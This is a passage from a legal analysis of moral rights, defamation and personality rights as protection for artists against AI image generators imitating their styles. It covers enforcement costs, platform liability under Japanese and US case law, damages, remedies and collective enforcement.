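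Defamation and personality claims do not require a work. Defamation law broadly protects people against false statements that damage their reputation. A racist cartoon with the illustrator's name on it falsely suggests that she drew it. An unsigned cartoon may suggest the same to readers who know her books, and a recognisable style would then help her as evidence that people thought the picture was hers. A clear label such as "AI image, not by [her name]" would remove most of that claim.

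Personality rights usually protect a person's name, face or voice. According to Bambauer and Woods, 38 American states have some form of the right of publicity. *When Style Becomes Substance* (2026) discusses that right as a possible way to protect artists from style imitation. Neubauer, Wynn and Bown (2026) are more doubtful. In *AI, Authorship, Copyright, and Human Originality*, they compared Britain, Germany and the United States and found that personality rights in all three gave no coherent protection against style imitation. Their view better fits the usual focus on name, face and voice. An illustrator's drawing style may identify her to readers as surely as her face does, but most of these laws were not written with drawings in mind.

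### Integrity for a whole body of work

Artists could avoid most of these difficulties if the right of integrity protected their work as a whole. Mondaq's law firm commentary *AI Art and the Integrity of Artistic Identity* argues that many imitations can together distort an artist's identity even if none copies a particular work. A rule that compares one picture with another misses this harm.

Haidar and Jiva describe what such a distortion might look like. Studio Ghibli drew Haru in *The Cat Returns* with sharp, angled expressions and Chihiro in *Spirited Away* with a softer nose and rounded eyes, but the ChatGPT portraits gave everyone more or less the same face. Someone who had seen hundreds of the portraits and none of the films could misunderstand what Ghibli's artists do.

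The traditional theory of moral rights also gives the proposal some support. If the law protects a painting because it expresses the painter's personality, it seems odd to ignore what the painter's pictures have in common, which may express that personality more clearly than any single canvas. Neubauer and colleagues would redefine a "work" to account for AI systems that imitate more than an author's exact expression, and would strengthen moral rights, including after the author's death.

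*When Style Becomes Substance* argues that style is concrete enough to protect, because a generator learns an artist's distinctive combination of elements and the law already protects the arrangement of elements in architecture. The comparison helps less than it seems to, because copyright in a building's design doesn't stop another architect from using the same kind of arches and brickwork in a different building. Protecting the style of an artist's whole body of work would give artists more than architects have.

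Free expression is the most serious objection. An ordinary integrity claim restricts what people may do with one artist's work, but the wider version would restrict what they may draw themselves. In the 2021 Tintin judgment, the court noted that Hopper had taken inspiration from Degas and Magritte, and that Hergé had learned from an earlier illustrator, Rabier. Mouron thought this was a poor excuse for copying Tintin, because inspiration and reproduction are different. He was right about that, but a right of integrity in style would erase the difference. Under such a right, Rabier's heirs might have been able to object to Tintin in France, where moral rights never expire.

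In such cases, French courts could try weighing each claim against free expression, as they already do in some copyright disputes. Wolters Kluwer's *Derivative works* describes the case of a painter who put three of a photographer's pictures into his own works. In 2015 the Cour de cassation overturned a judgment against him because the lower court had not explained how it had balanced the two sides' rights. The court that reheard the case in 2018 rejected his defence, partly because he admitted that other photographs of the same kind would have served him just as well. Courts would face much harder choices with a cartoonist who wants to make fun of the loneliness in Hopper's paintings, because the cartoonist cannot switch to another painter's style.

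It is less clear how far this objection protects purely automated pictures. Westkamp (2025) criticises an argument that would let AI developers rely on pastiche or free expression as if the AI itself were exercising those freedoms. This criticism is strong against a company that generates pictures in bulk with no human idea behind them, but weaker against the cartoonist, who uses a generator but has something to say.

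The American law professor Amy Adler argues in *Against Moral Rights* (2009) that the right of integrity endangers the art it is meant to protect, because changing or even destroying existing works can be artistically important. Tushnet (2009), in *Amy Adler on moral rights*, quotes a passage in which Adler speaks of "freeing art from the control of the artist" and questions why visual art should be exempt from the normal rules of property and contract. According to Illicit Cultural Property's *Adler on Moral Rights* (2009), she complained that scholars criticised moral rights mainly for not reaching far enough. Proposals to extend the right of integrity to style would expand a right she already considers harmful to art.

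Marabout's paintings are a good example of what she wanted to protect, since they would make no sense without Tintin and Hopper. Her argument has less force for a website that sells thousands of cheap imitations, which don't modify an earlier work or comment on anything. Someone can agree with her about Marabout and still think that selling those imitations wrongs the artist being imitated. It is hard to write a rule that would prohibit such sales without also prohibiting paintings like Marabout's.

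A legislature could limit the extended right to commercial AI systems, living artists and large-scale imitation. Those limits would answer much of the free expression objection, and Rabier's heirs could not sue. But a judge would still have to decide where one artist's style ends, and the right would no longer protect any particular work against change. It would be much closer to the separate right against commercial AI imitation that Adobe proposed to the U.S. Copyright Office.

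## Enforcing moral rights against millions of images

More than 130 million ChatGPT users made over 700 million images in the first week after OpenAI added its new image generator in March 2025, according to OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that by September 2026, people were making over 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, including through other companies' products. An artist with a valid moral rights claim against some of these images still has to find them, decide whom to pursue and pay the costs of enforcement.

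### What one artist would face

There seem to be no public figures on how often ChatGPT users name a particular artist, so the shares and costs in this example are assumptions. Suppose one image in 100,000 comes from a prompt that names a certain illustrator, users publish 20% of those images, and 2% of the published ones carry her name as if she had made them.

| | First week, March 2025 | One week, September 2026 |
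|---|---|---|
| All images (OpenAI's figures) | 700 million | 3 billion |
| Images whose prompt names her (assumed 1 in 100,000) | 7,000 | 30,000 |
| Published images (assumed 20% of those) | 1,400 | 6,000 |
| Published under her name (assumed 2% of those) | 28 | 120 |
| Cost of finding and reporting every false name (assumed $20 each) | $560 | $2,400 |
| Cost of suing over every false name (assumed $20,000 each) | $560,000 | $2.4 million |

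At the 2026 rate, reporting the false names would cost her about $125,000 a year. The other 98% of the published imitations would stay online, because the right of attribution does not cover them. Each $20 report would also cost at least 100 times as much as the image, based on the roughly 2 to 19 cents that OpenAI charged developers for a square image in April 2025.

The first assumption could be much too low for a famous artist. Greg Rutkowski's name appeared in about 93,000 of the roughly 10 million Stable Diffusion prompts that Lexica tracked in 2022, or just under 1%. At that rate, ChatGPT would have produced 6.5 million images with his name in the prompt in its first week, and 26,000 would have been published under his name. But Stable Diffusion's early users were enthusiasts whose prompts nobody filtered, while ChatGPT was supposed to refuse prompts that named living artists.

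Sometimes a single image generator produces many false attributions. When ChatGPT put real cartoonists' signatures on fake *New Yorker* cartoons, each user posted a different picture, but OpenAI could in principle have prevented all the false signatures by fixing the generator. A cartoonist in that position has good reason to pursue OpenAI before the individual users.

### Who is responsible for a picture?

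Several people and companies can contribute to one picture. A developer trains the model, someone else may fine-tune it, and a service lets people use it. A user then writes the prompt and posts the result on a website. When someone uses ChatGPT, OpenAI is both the developer and the company running the service.

If a user adds an artist's signature to a picture and sells it, she is the obvious defendant, but she may be anonymous or have no money. If the generator added the signature, the artist can argue that the service itself made the false attribution, and the service can change its system. The developer of a downloadable model usually has no connection with the user and no control over what she makes.

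Someone who fine-tunes a model on one artist's work, as Ogbogu Kalu and 5you did, is responsible for the copies he made for training. It is harder to hold him responsible for a false signature that a stranger adds to one of the model's images months later, unless he encouraged people to pass the images off as the artist's. Putting the artist's name on the model is not, by itself, that kind of encouragement.

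The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that in the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act shields websites that host the pictures from liability for their users' copyright infringement under certain conditions. One common condition is that the websites let copyright owners report infringing material and have it removed. An artist can use this procedure against a copy of her drawing, but it is poorly suited to a new picture with her name on it, which may not infringe any copyright. Jane Friedman faced a similar problem in her dispute with Amazon.

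### The *Tokimeki Memorial* memory cards

The best-known ruling on who is responsible for other people's alterations to a work comes from Japan and concerns *Tokimeki Memorial*, a dating game made by Konami. The player takes the role of a schoolboy who hopes that a particular girl will declare her love on graduation day. The game scores him on nine visible qualities, such as science, sports and appearance, and on three hidden ones that record what the girl thinks of him. Improving one score lowers others, so no player can score highly on most of the nine.

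Another company imported and sold memory cards with ready-made scores. Most of the card's 13 blocks of data made the player brilliant at almost everything just after starting school, and girls appeared much earlier than Konami had planned. Two blocks took the player straight to the last days before graduation, with scores that guaranteed the declaration of love.

The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment on a case where use of a memory card was held* (2001) found that using the card infringed Konami's right of integrity because it changed scores that expressed the hero's personality, taking the story beyond its intended limits. Players made the changes, but the court held the seller liable because the card was "intended exclusively to modify" the game and the seller had put it into circulation for others to use. The court presumed that people who bought the card had used it, and reasoned that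 the infringement would not have happened without the seller.

The ruling gives authors broad protection, because it applied even though the players were changing the story on their own consoles and not publishing anything. In 1992, an American appeals court gave much less protection in a case about the economic right to control adaptations. It let a company sell the Game Genie, a device for altering Nintendo games, because a player's temporary changes did not create an adaptation.

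Even so, the Japanese courts required a change to a protected work. Konami had also complained that the card ruined the "game balance" (the difficult choices between studying, sports and dating). The Osaka High Court (1999), whose decision the Supreme Court upheld, accepted that designing this balance may have been the most painstaking part of making the game. But it called the balance an idea and protected only the story and images. Artists have the same difficulty with style, which may take decades to develop and still not count as a work.

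### Does an image generator resemble the card?

The memory card is a poor analogy for a general image generator. The court could presume that buyers had altered the game because the card had no other purpose. A ChatGPT subscriber may only have made birthday invitations, so nobody can presume that the subscriber has altered an artist's drawing.

OpenAI nevertheless advertises editing, promoting Images 2.5 as better at preserving the subjects of reference photos and more reliable at following editing instructions. An illustrator could cite this advertising if users kept uploading and altering her drawings. But people also edit their own holiday photos, so the feature is not made exclusively for infringement.

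An app sold for removing signatures from other people's drawings would be much closer to the card, as would a small add-on model made only to redraw the heroine of one manga in scenes its author would reject. 5you's model also had a narrow purpose, but it was to make new pictures in Kim Jung Gi's style. If a new picture alters none of Kim's drawings, its user does not infringe the right of integrity, and 5you cannot be liable for helping.

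Liability in Japan may extend further than it did in *Tokimeki Memorial*. Under the Civil Code, which the Supreme Court cited, anyone who aids a wrongful act is jointly responsible for it. The government's advisers on AI and copyright have also suggested that a company is more likely to be responsible if it knows its generator often produces infringing copies and does nothing. An artist whose signature keeps appearing on generated pictures could make a similar argument about false attribution, though no Japanese court seems to have considered it.

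### The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox*

American law became less favourable to this kind of argument on 25 March 2026, when the US Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, because it kept serving customers whose accounts had repeatedly been caught downloading pirated music. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, but all nine justices ruled for Cox, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

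Under the majority's rule, a company is liable for contributing to its customers' copyright infringement only if it induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. The majority relied on two earlier cases. In 1984, the Court cleared the maker of a video recorder because it also had lawful uses. In 2005, it found the file-sharing company Grokster liable for actively encouraging infringement, for example by marketing its software to users of Napster, a similar service.

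Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the majority had limited the law without good reason. She would have allowed other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting, which is close to the rule in Japan's Civil Code. The difference matters for a company that knows about infringement and does nothing, but less for a product like the memory card, because something made exclusively for infringement would also be "tailored" to it under *Cox*.

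Copyright owners can also sue a company for vicarious liability if it profits directly from its users' infringement and can supervise them. The appeals court in *Cox* rejected this claim because customers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case. The claim fits an image generator better than an internet provider. OpenAI, for example, checks prompts and pictures and charges developers according to how much they generate. But vicarious liability still requires that someone infringed a right, so it doesn't help against style imitation.

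Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney over pictures of their characters, and Midjourney is already relying on *Cox* in its defense. In July 2026 it asked the court to reject the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement. It argues that the studios have not alleged any active encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' reply that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

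Advertising could be decisive in such cases. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* quotes a commentator on a similar suit against the AI company MiniMax as saying that other services can also generate Spider-Man but do not advertise it. A studio can use such advertising as evidence because copying Spider-Man may infringe copyright. Midjourney's list of 4,700 artists is just as explicit, but it mainly encouraged people to imitate styles, which copyright law allows.

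*Cox* probably also applies to VARA, which is part of the Copyright Act. It does not directly affect the Lanham Act, which has its own case law on liability for helping others violate it. Artists can still sue a company for its own acts, such as displaying their names in its showcase.

### What courts have awarded

Damages in moral rights cases vary enormously:

| Case | What the defendant did | Award |
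|---|---|---|
| 5Pointz (United States) | Whitewashed 45 works of graffiti | $6.75 million |
| *The Asphalt Jungle* (France) | Showed a colourised version of a black-and-white film | 600,000 francs (about €91,000) |
| *Tokimeki Memorial* (Japan) | Sold 522 cards that altered a game | ¥1 million for the integrity violation |

In the United States, the Copyright Act allows awards of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement without proof of actual loss. An illustrator whose pictures circulate online could rarely get this under the Visual Artists Rights Act (VARA), which excludes most of her work.

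The Japanese award is a better guide to what she might receive for altered copies. The Osaka High Court considered the number of cards sold, the seller's profit and the nature of the violation. The seller had imported 700 cards for ¥1,260 each and sold 522 of them for ¥2,980 each, which left about ¥670,000 before other expenses, so the award was larger than the seller's profit. A similar sum might deter someone who sells a small fine-tuned model, but it would be negligible to a large AI company.

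### Orders, corrections and prosecutions

For an artist who mainly wants the pictures to stop, an injunction may be more useful than damages. But an injunction binds only the defendant, so an order against one user does not prevent another from making the same picture. An order requiring a service to stop adding the artist's signature would protect her against all its users, and the service could check compliance by testing its own generator.

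An order to block an artist's name from prompts would go further than most attribution claims justify, because many people who type the name keep the picture to themselves or label it honestly. A court could more easily order a company to remove the name from its advertising, or to stop presenting generated pictures as the artist's work.

Withdrawing a model is the most drastic remedy. A court might order it for a model made only to alter one author's characters, but withdrawing a general generator over a few dozen false signatures would be disproportionate. Withdrawal also works much better for a model that runs on a company's servers than for one that people have already downloaded, like 5you's.

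A correction could help when buyers or clients have seen the false attribution, for instance if the seller had to tell them that the artist did not make the picture. Courts may still refuse to order one. When Konami asked for apologies in two national newspapers, the Osaka High Court found them unnecessary given the nature and degree of the violation. If a picture has spread through hundreds of social media accounts, a correction on the first account would reach few of the people who saw the picture.

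Criminal law helps artists because the state pays for the investigation and can identify anonymous sellers. Japan and Korea both punish false attribution with up to a year in prison. Prosecutors are more likely to act against a dealer who has sold many forged prints than against a fan who posted one picture. They would also face the difficult question of whether an AI picture counts as a "work".

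### Acting together

Artists could share the costs of enforcement, but this is harder for moral rights than for economic rights. An illustrator can transfer her reproduction right to a collecting society, which can then license it and sue over it in its own name. In France, Japan and Korea she cannot transfer her moral rights, so the society would normally need her authority for each case, and she could withdraw that authority.

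The rights also depend on what each artist wants. One painter may object to any change to her pictures, while another enjoys seeing fans rework them. A society that complained about every altered picture would sometimes act against its members' wishes, so it could keep a register of what each member objects to.

A society could do much of the expensive work even without owning the rights. If 500 illustrators shared a monitoring system that cost $500,000 a year, each would pay $1,000, compared with the $125,000 in the example above. People would need to check the system's results, because software could easily mistake "in the style of" for a false signature. The society could also collect evidence that one generator was responsible for many of the false names, and negotiate with the company that runs it.

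Pooling money matters even more in a lawsuit against an AI company. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) describes a 29 September order in the studios' case. It requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. Disney can pay experts to search such a collection, but a freelance illustrator almost certainly cannot. A claim about a false signature needs much less evidence, so it is more realistic for an artist without the support of a large organisation.

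Class actions let a few people sue for everyone in the same position, but the claims must have enough in common. VARA claims usually don't, because a court would have to decide for each picture whether it was a work of visual art and whether the change harmed that artist's honour. A complaint about one company practice, such as publishing a list of names or stripping signatures from training pictures, is better suited to a class action. According to Law360, the 3D artist whose claim against Meta failed at the first attempt had proposed a class action over a company practice.

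The judge in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the artists' case against Midjourney and three other companies, will not hear arguments on whether to certify a class until September 2027. Even if he declines, a victory for the five artists with Lanham Act claims could help other artists on the list. Midjourney could comply by deleting only those five names, but any of the other artists might then sue.
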